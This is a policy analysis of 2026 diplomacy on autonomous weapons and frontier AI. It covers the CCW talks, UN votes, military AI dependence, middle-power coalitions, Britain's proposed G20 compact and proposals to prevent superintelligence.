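The rolling text of December 2025 had two tiers. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this second tier, states should, for example, limit the types of target, the area and duration of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make on its own. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission through machine learning during use. These practical measures added more than the prohibitions, which mostly restated existing law, but most of them were only recommendations.

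States that wanted strict rules kept a broad definition in the final report. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, In den Bosch put on record that the group had considered and rejected proposals to define a weapon by its designers' purpose or its main function. The definition depends instead on what the system can do. A drone may have both a remote-control mode and an autonomous one, so under a definition based on purpose, its manufacturer could describe it as remote-controlled and avoid the rules.

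The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. The chair deleted this paragraph on the second-to-last day of the talks, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the report. Armenia said it would have liked the text to address the risks of transfer and diversion, and Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going further.

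The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted much more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). The chair's summary of the agreed elements does not mention this ban.

Türkiye joined the consensus but stated for the record that the word "must" in the report reflected only duties each state already had. This reservation matters because Türkiye has not joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of the modern rules on attacks. It also said that human control need not be constant or direct, that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate arms development, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

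The group adopted the report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Austria later complained that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) identifies the United States and Russia as the states that pushed to weaken the report. But delegations discussed the paragraphs on human control in an informal evening session, so it is hard to trace their wording to particular governments.

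### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*.

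Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a compromise with a deadline of 2028. At the conference it gained the support of a clear majority. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, and talks on the mandate then moved behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed:

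| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | First a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
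| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" by consensus | An instrument |

Russia's delegation reportedly had no authority to accept "negotiations" of any kind, so the majority gave up that word, the promise of a protocol and the reference to prohibitions. The majority kept the two-year timetable and a task more specific than further discussion. In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat who took part says military powers put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility".

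The consensus rule explains much of this result. Failure to agree would have meant no new rules, which suited Russia and the United States, so they could wait while the other side made repeated concessions to save the process. Those concessions don't guarantee a better result in 2028, because the same states can block the instrument itself. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, nevertheless expects the new talks to work out which weapons the law forbids and which it should only regulate.

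### Majority votes in New York

Since 2023, Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them before the full Assembly does:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
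| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Over three years, Austria and its partners moved a large majority from asking for a report to asking for negotiations, with little change in the number of supporters. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second set up informal consultations in New York. The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

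Those 163 votes are an overestimate of support for a treaty, because an "instrument" could be voluntary. Midway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A monitoring group that tracks governments' general positions counts 130 in favour of a treaty. The difference may be partly because the General Assembly has 65 more members than the CCW.

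The vote also did not change the positions of the states that could block the Geneva talks. Three weeks after 163 countries asked for negotiations, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiations". A resolution can show that an objector is isolated, but Russia and the United States were willing to be isolated.

The Netherlands and South Korea introduced a separate resolution on military AI in 2024. The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2 (Russia and North Korea), with 6 abstentions. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to AI in the military domain and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A 2025 resolution was the Assembly's first on the risks of combining AI with the command and control of nuclear weapons. These resolutions gave countries outside the main military alliances a way to take part in the debate, but they do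 not restrict any system.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The same two countries had also started a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. These bring together governments, companies and researchers to agree on principles and practical tools, not treaties. The first two summits attracted about 60 endorsements each, but the third attracted far fewer:

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
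|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The A Coruña text covered compliance with the law, continued human involvement and help for countries with less expertise. None of this was binding, so the burden of signing can't fully explain why support fell by about 40%. Ariga suggests that governments were reluctant to accept limits their rivals might ignore. Some were also unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing would develop, and did not want to endorse principles that might later cause trouble.

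American policy had changed by then. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, which Ariga quotes, directs the armed forces to deploy frontier models within 30 days of their public release. It accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An ally that signed a text on careful testing could have ended up criticising its main supplier. China had already declined to endorse the Seoul text, so the change in American policy does not explain China's absence.

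Only 35 states endorsed the A Coruña summit text in the same year that 163 voted in New York for negotiations on autonomous weapons. States voting in New York were agreeing to start talks, whereas the summit text describes how a country's own armed forces should behave, which gives defence ministries more reason to object. The 163 votes are therefore a poor guide to how many states would accept restrictions on their own weapons.

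### Principles and arms industries

A government's support for limits on military AI is more convincing if those limits would restrict its own forces or arms industry. New Zealand and Panama give up little by opposing weapons they are unlikely to build. France, Germany and Italy, which joined the October call for negotiations, have large arms industries and would have more to lose. Their support is the best evidence that the campaign for a treaty appeals to more than just states with nothing at stake.

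Türkiye is a leading exporter of armed drones, and it openly protected that industry in its September statement. It still helped the experts reach consensus on a definition that probably covers some systems its companies would like to sell. Israel has also used AI extensively in war, but it does not claim to lead on this issue, and its votes match its military policy.

South Korea is harder to judge. It has shown real commitment to common principles by hosting the Seoul summit, helping to lead the military AI resolution and being one of the first states to accept the chair's revised text in September. However, the initiatives it leads are voluntary, it has a growing arms industry and a hostile nuclear neighbour, and it has not yet had to give up a weapon to uphold those principles.

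Ukraine has strong reasons both to use autonomous weapons and to want limits on Russia's. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in 2022, explosive Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection because SpaceX had not activated its Starlink satellite service there. A drone that can find and attack a target by itself doesn't need that connection, so autonomy protects an army against both enemy jamming and a foreign supplier's decisions. This makes autonomy difficult to give up during an invasion.

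### Armies that depend on foreign AI

Most middle powers will buy much of their military AI, or build it with foreign chips and models. Gupta compares this to India's purchase of French Rafale fighter jets. France kept the source code for the radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to make major changes, including adding its own weapons. Foreign AI adds to this problem because the supplier can alter the model after the sale. The supplier could also slow the service slightly or replace the best version with an older one, and the customer might not be able to prove it.

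Interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems together, deepens this dependence. Ariga warns that allies could deploy AI that has not passed the safeguards and legal reviews they publicly support, because they need to stay compatible with American systems. For example, a Dutch or South Korean diplomat could negotiate a careful text on testing while the country's air force installs an American update that nobody in that country has examined.

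A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how little control foreign customers have over the terms of use for AI models. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took over the work within hours. For a time, Anthropic's contract had limited autonomous weapons more strictly than any treaty did. The American government could look for another supplier and Anthropic could defend itself in American courts, but a foreign army using the same model would have had no say in the outcome.

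Gupta wants contracts to prohibit suppliers from withdrawing a service during a conflict and to require them to disclose important changes to a model. The disclosure requirement is easier to defend. A complete ban on withdrawal would protect a country under attack, but it would also force a company to keep serving an army that was using its model to commit war crimes. An exception for serious violations of the law would help if the parties to the contract could agree on who decides whether a violation has occurred.

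Countries that host data centres also risk attacks on them. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, the first publicly confirmed attacks on commercial AI infrastructure. If a data centre handles both hospital records and military targeting, an enemy may argue that it is a lawful target. Gupta therefore proposes separate buildings and companies for military work. The Emirates could require this of companies on its territory without waiting for a treaty, although separate sites would cost more.

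Ariga thinks the allies could use their position in American-led supply chains, particularly through Pax Silica, to set common requirements for testing, record-keeping and incident reports. These requirements would apply to systems before armies buy them. South Korea and the Netherlands are well placed to try, since both supply parts of the chip industry and have led the talks on responsible use of military AI. But the United States would be the largest customer affected, and neither country has shown much willingness to risk its alliance over such a demand.

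### A treaty without the great powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons will now have to do so outside the CCW. They could negotiate independently, as the sponsors of the Mine Ban Treaty did, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote. The Assembly used a vote to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus.

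Such a treaty could restore what the experts deleted in September. Members could promise not to build or export autonomous weapons that fail agreed tests, and could ban systems that target people. The treaty might also affect manufacturers in countries that don't join. If many of the 130 states that favour a treaty refused to buy weapons that broke its rules, a Turkish company, for example, would have a commercial reason to offer a version with stricter human control. This would work best with buyers at peace, because a government expecting an invasion would probably buy effective weapons even if they broke the rules.

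The obvious objection is that the treaty would not bind the most important developers, users and exporters of the weapons. Russia, the United States, Israel and Türkiye oppose binding rules, and China wants to proceed by consensus. Recent departures from the Mine Ban Treaty also suggest that some members would leave if they felt threatened. Cheating would also be easier, because a software update can turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one without changing how it looks.

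This objection is hard to answer for the wars now under way, because no treaty among Austria, Mexico and New Zealand would change how Russia uses its drones. It is weaker for the spread of such weapons over the next decade, when dozens of countries will decide what to buy and whether to make their own. An agreement with similar content that included the great powers would be better, but their conduct in November suggests they would accept only guidance, or rules that repeat existing law.

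Under the new mandate, many governments will want to let the Geneva talks run until 2028 before they support a rival process, and Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Waiting could bring states that prefer the CCW, such as Britain, into it. But it would also give manufacturers two more years to sell autonomous weapons that armies would then have to give up.

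## Coalitions without the United States and China

A treaty on autonomous weapons could at least restrain the dozens of countries that can build or buy them. Frontier models are harder for other countries to restrain, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. Some politicians and analysts nevertheless think those other countries could achieve more together than they do separately.

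The idea gained a prominent supporter in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the rules-based order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition". According to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*, he called for closer coordination among middle powers in response to economic coercion and received a standing ovation. William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes him as favouring a different coalition for each issue, with "partners who share enough common ground to act together", rather than a permanent bloc.

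For AI, the case for such a coalition rests on four premises:

1. These states share enough interests to want the same thing.
2. Together they hold something that the United States, China or the labs need.
3. They can agree to use it.
4. Using it would change what the leaders do.

The argument works only if all four hold. If each were 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 24%. A coalition that only aims to protect its members needs less, because a shared fallback or a joint team of cyber defenders is useful even if no lab changes anything.

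### Shared interests

The June 2026 cut-off is the best evidence for the first premise, because it affected both close allies and distant customers. Nine days earlier, Chatham House had urged middle powers worried about AI-assisted hacking to coordinate, warning that geopolitical alignment would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The American order soon proved that warning right. By October, Chatham House thought other middle powers increasingly realised they needed to cooperate.

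However, governments that share a fear don't necessarily want the same things. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that AI safety campaigners have been asking middle powers to use their scarce influence for the benefit of the whole world. If Canada made an American lab delay a dangerous model, everybody would be safer, but Canada would bear the consequences of the dispute. Leicht thinks governments now focus more on their own interests and have little to spare for global missions. Governments prioritized capacity-building at the UN, which supports this view.

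The interests of small and middle powers conflict in places. The Emirates wants to host American models, and South Korea wants to sell memory chips to the companies that run them. These countries therefore seem to share an interest in cyber defence, warnings about accidents and steady access to AI, but probably not in anything that would slow the labs down.

### Something the leaders need

American developers rely on machines, memory and chemicals from Europe and East Asia. Brookings points to a less obvious asset, existing government spending. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of works, goods and services a year. If they spent 1% of that on AI from suppliers that met common conditions, it would come to €20 billion, twice the public funding planned for Europe's AI gigafactories, and it would recur every year. Japan and South Korea could add their own purchases.

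Chatham House suggests that a bloc could also bargain directly with AI companies, because both sides want customers to trust the companies' products and want to avoid disruptions that spread through whole systems.

The columnist Gideon Rachman is more doubtful, writing in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing models for robots and factories, illustrates the problem. It has 44 investors and can draw on decades of Japanese industrial experience, which American labs can't easily copy. But its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will remain exposed to American law.

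Brookings wants middle powers to make the mutual dependence more visible, but not to use their supply positions to apply pressure, which it says would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It therefore accepts the second premise but rejects the most direct route from it to the fourth. The coalition it proposes is meant to preserve members' freedom to choose their technology, and would not necessarily affect how an American lab tests a model.

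### Agreeing to use it

Brookings discusses two precedents from European industry for the third premise, one encouraging and one discouraging. The Airbus aircraft project was run by a company with its own finances, binding orders from its first customers and clear responsibility for delivery. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a common European data and cloud system, had an association for writing standards, little capital and nobody responsible for a finished product. After years of work it had produced no rival to the American cloud companies.

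Brookings proposes that a supermajority of members decide on major spending, so that no single government could hold out. Members that stopped contributing would lose access to shared computing, models and contracts. This second rule partly answers one of Leicht's objections to an ambitious coalition, which is that its members would have much to gain by defecting. A member has reason to stay if

*p* × *V* + *b* > *k* + *x*

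Here *p* is how much the member's departure would lower the coalition's chance of success, and *V* is what success is worth to the member. *b* is the value of the shared benefits it would lose by leaving, *k* is the cost of staying, such as American tariffs, and *x* is whatever the United States offers it to leave.

Suppose twenty countries in a coalition each value independent safety tests at $10 billion. If an ordinary member leaves, the coalition's chance of success falls by two percentage points, so the member loses $200 million in expected safety benefits. If staying would cost it $500 million in tariffs, it leaves even without an offer from Washington and hopes the others succeed. If leaving would also lose it $400 million in shared computing and contracts, it stays unless Washington offers more than $100 million.

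A state that is the only maker of an essential machine matters far more to the coalition. If its departure would lower the chance of success by 40 percentage points, it would stay unless Washington offered it more than $2.9 billion to leave, even if tariffs cost it $1.5 billion. But Washington could do most of the damage to the coalition by winning over that one state.

Chatham House's study of AI crises (2026) describes international coordination as "close to impossible" under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are struggling with a widening gap in capacity. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to use the aftermath to advance coordination. A crisis could make governments value safety more, but it could also lead each of them to ask Washington separately for protection.

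### Changing what the leaders do

Leicht rejects the fourth premise almost entirely. He expects labs to respond to any burdensome foreign rule by enlisting the American government. In his view, such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, because officials could settle the details quietly and companies got used to complying before any opposition formed. AI is now too prominent for that. "The heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," he writes. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, also expects Europe to have to follow the American lead, as he says in the Chatham House interview *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026).

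Leicht thinks the attempt can even do harm. American supporters of AI regulation already have to deny accusations that they want to import European rules, and a public campaign from abroad to constrain the United States would make those accusations more believable.

Governments outside the United States and China have had some influence on AI labs. OpenAI repaired weaknesses that British testers had found, several companies published safety frameworks around the deadline set in Seoul, and the EU's obligations for frontier labs became enforceable on time despite American objections. But none of these changes burdened the labs much. No outside government is known to have made a lab withhold a valuable model, which is the kind of change campaigners most want.

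Leicht would rather have middle powers prepare for models they can't control. They could strengthen their defences against misuse, speed up the development of protective technology, and plan for a future in which income moves from their workers to American labs. This strategy doesn't depend on the second or fourth premise. He concedes that countries which first became strong by pursuing their own interests might later influence how others develop AI. He advises the Astralis Foundation, whose grant programme includes work on leverage.

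### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, headed the list. The statement makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
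2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

This goes further than any declaration that Washington or Beijing has offered these countries. But the first demand does not specify who would make the tests mandatory. It is addressed to companies, which can adopt a rule and later drop it. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the EU and South Korea already require developers to evaluate their models, and South Korea did not sign. The statement also includes no dates, funding or numerical thresholds.

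The other signatory countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, probably counting Finland twice because its president and prime minister had both signed. The statement invited leaders of other countries to add their names.

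At least six of the twenty had also joined Pax Silica. The State Department's draft warning against "duplicative initiatives", which had become public a month earlier, evidently did not deter them from signing a statement without obligations, but it might have more effect on a coalition with funding and rules. The Netherlands was the only one of the main holders of chip supply-chain assets to sign the call. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not sign.

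Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees but gives no reasons, so their motives must be inferred. At the UN, the United States had already rejected international control of AI. India had signed a joint statement with the United States against the "paralysis of fear", and Japan prefers guidance to binding duties. France would soon launch its own initiative. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement and may have thought that signing one side's demands would make this harder.

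It is too early to say that the call changed anyone's conduct. Burnham's proposals in November repeated two of its themes, independent checks and incident reports, but Britain had supported testing since 2023 and might have proposed them anyway.

### The Paris Call and the British-Norwegian statement

In February, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) argued that smaller and regional gatherings were more likely than mass summits to produce solutions. Governments tried two smaller formats in November.

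Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

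Three days later, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It covers computing, defence, testing, research and international governance. The ministers committed only to "explore" collaboration, and the statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

The table sets these two texts beside the September call and the agreement that Britain now wants from the G20.

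| Text | Parties | Outside testing | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory before release | Governments share reports |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | "Where appropriate" | Shared alerts |
| British-Norwegian statement, 12 November | Two countries | Testing bodies share methods | No specific promise |
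| "Manchester Compact", proposed on 30 November | The G20, if its members agree | Independent experts can check developers | Developers report quickly |

The Paris text, which the labs also signed, had weaker wording on testing than the September call, which they didn't sign. These labs already let some outsiders test their models, so agreeing to testing "where appropriate" may change little. The alerts could matter more, because with a working system the EU would have learned of July's break-in at Hugging Face sooner than it did from a company blog post.

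The agreement with Britain may be the most useful of the three texts for Norway, because Norway is outside both the EU and the international network of testing institutes. It links AI Norway, a government body, directly to Britain's AI Security Institute and brings in the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. It could help Norwegian officials judge the models they buy, though it will not influence a lab in California.

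### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain will chair the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. His government had not yet decided what the agreement should contain. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

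Burnham followed with an outline on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". The institute said this was speeding up development, but that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

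Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

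Governments could check the second and third guardrails fairly easily, by asking whether a lab had reported an incident or let the experts in. The first is harder to check because it describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. A compact could commit labs to stop training when they lose the ability to supervise a model, but the outline does not include that commitment.

American policy already contains weak versions of some of this. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release, as Chatham House notes. In May, the US treasury secretary said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A compact that repeated these two commitments would therefore show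 little British influence. It would show much more if it required incident reports to foreign governments or gave foreign testers a right of access. The White House's request in September that labs withhold models from Britain's institute suggests that a right of access would be hard to obtain.

The G20 has also just moved in the opposite direction. Under the American presidency, its ministers endorsed the "Carolina Principles", which oppose new AI regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. China also supported the principles, which TechRepublic attributes to tactics rather than shared beliefs, since low guardrails help both powers keep their markets. It also reports that European delegates still had concerns. When the September call was published, it carried the names of leaders or ministers from only five of the G20's 19 member countries, along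 with the European Commission.

The G20 is still an attractive forum for such coalitions. Vinjamuri, in *Can Middle Powers Make the US-Led G20 Relevant?*, sees its value in combining middle powers' ambition with access to the great powers. It can also act without one of them. When the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, the other members adopted a declaration anyway, as SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder* recounts. An agreement on frontier AI without the United States would be a poor substitute for one that included it, because most of the labs are there. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, supports British leadership but says it needs both the United States and China to take part.

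British policy at home complicates the plan. The government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and it has rejected compulsory tests of frontier models for now. This order is sensible because a lab can leave one market to avoid a test, but it can't easily leave all of the G20. But Burnham will be asking other governments to accept independent checks that British law doesn't require. Any G20 member that prefers delay can also hold up British legislation by refusing to agree.

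British ministers want to lead other middle powers without upsetting Washington. Reuters reported that when Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, announced closer work with them in April, she said it should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026), however, recommends that "coalitions of the willing" be an overarching aim of British policy, including during the G20 year. The two approaches are compatible if Britain first seeks a compact with everyone and turns to a smaller agreement only if that fails. It could invite the countries behind the September call to adopt the AI Security Institute's standards even if the G20 refused. Burnham has already offered other countries the institute's expertise, which Britain can share without G20 approval.

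### Two designs for preventing superintelligence

Some researchers want governments to go much further and stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their proposals differ over who should act first.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside a monitored facility. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against states that stayed out, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

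These limits would affect middle powers directly. The ban on training begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of South Korea's threshold. Britain's public research computers, rated at 21 AI exaFLOPS, could reach the ban's threshold in under six days at a tenth of that speed. South Korea would probably have to abandon its plan to train a frontier model. Countries could keep using existing models, but a ministry that ran Kimi K3 as a fallback on the recommended 64 chips would have to put those chips in a monitored facility.

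Other states would have little say over these terms. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. It could admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a case for a seat, because the plan relies on controlling chips and the equipment that makes them. Kenya and Norway would more likely be asked to sign a text that others had already written.

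Even so, the United States and China would need other countries' cooperation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. States without nuclear weapons won concessions in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the nuclear powers similarly needed their cooperation. South Korea or France could ask for guaranteed access to permitted AI in return for giving up large training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access and security benefits, but they expect the United States and China to be able to suppress other countries' AI development if persuasion fails, which would leave holdouts with less bargaining power than the non-nuclear states had.

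In the opposite design, middle powers move first and force the leaders to stop. Leicht describes such a plan from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, in which middle powers go as far as threatening a former ally with sabotage of critical digital infrastructure. He credits the organisations with being honest about what success would require, but calls the plan politically impossible. It offers no way to back out and rewards any member that defects.

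Disagreement over this plan depends largely on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. A government that believed that figure, and thought a threat could substantially reduce the risk, might accept almost any loss of trade, but most governments do not act as if they believe it. The plan could also be dangerous itself, because a nuclear-armed state might treat sabotage as an act of war.

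Neither design has enough political support today, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. But Leicht expects middle powers to remain tempted to use their leverage. He warns that countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development if the next few years went badly for them, even if doing so ruined their own economies. This gives the United States and China a reason to include them in an agreement before they feel desperate.

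### Verifying and mediating

Middle powers could have a role in an agreement even if they didn't write it. The Astralis Foundation thinks they could evaluate AI models independently and verify agreements as neutral parties. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on checking each other themselves, because neither trusts the other, but concede that inspections could leak sensitive information. An inspector from a third country could reduce this risk by examining the chips and reporting only whether they were within the limits.

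The inspector would need the trust of both the United States and China, which would be hard for Britain to win. Britain has the best testers of any middle power, but it belongs to Pax Silica, and the US government has already interrupted its institute's access to new models. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Britain would report an American violation. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, but it has more experience bringing American and Chinese researchers together.

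Mediation requires less technical skill and no inspection rights. Chatham House names Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as good hosts for private channels during a crisis caused by AI and hacking. Washington and Beijing agreed in May to reopen their official talks on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. They don't need a mediator while those talks are going well, but they may need one if the talks stall. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen, and Rachman reports that they agreed on nothing significant.

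Governments can practise verification before the great powers ask for it. Norway and Britain could let each other's inspectors into a public data centre to see whether the inspectors can tell a large training run from ordinary use. Neither country would need permission from Washington or Beijing to test the method on its own computers. A commercial data centre running an American lab's models would be a better test, but the two governments would probably need the lab's consent.
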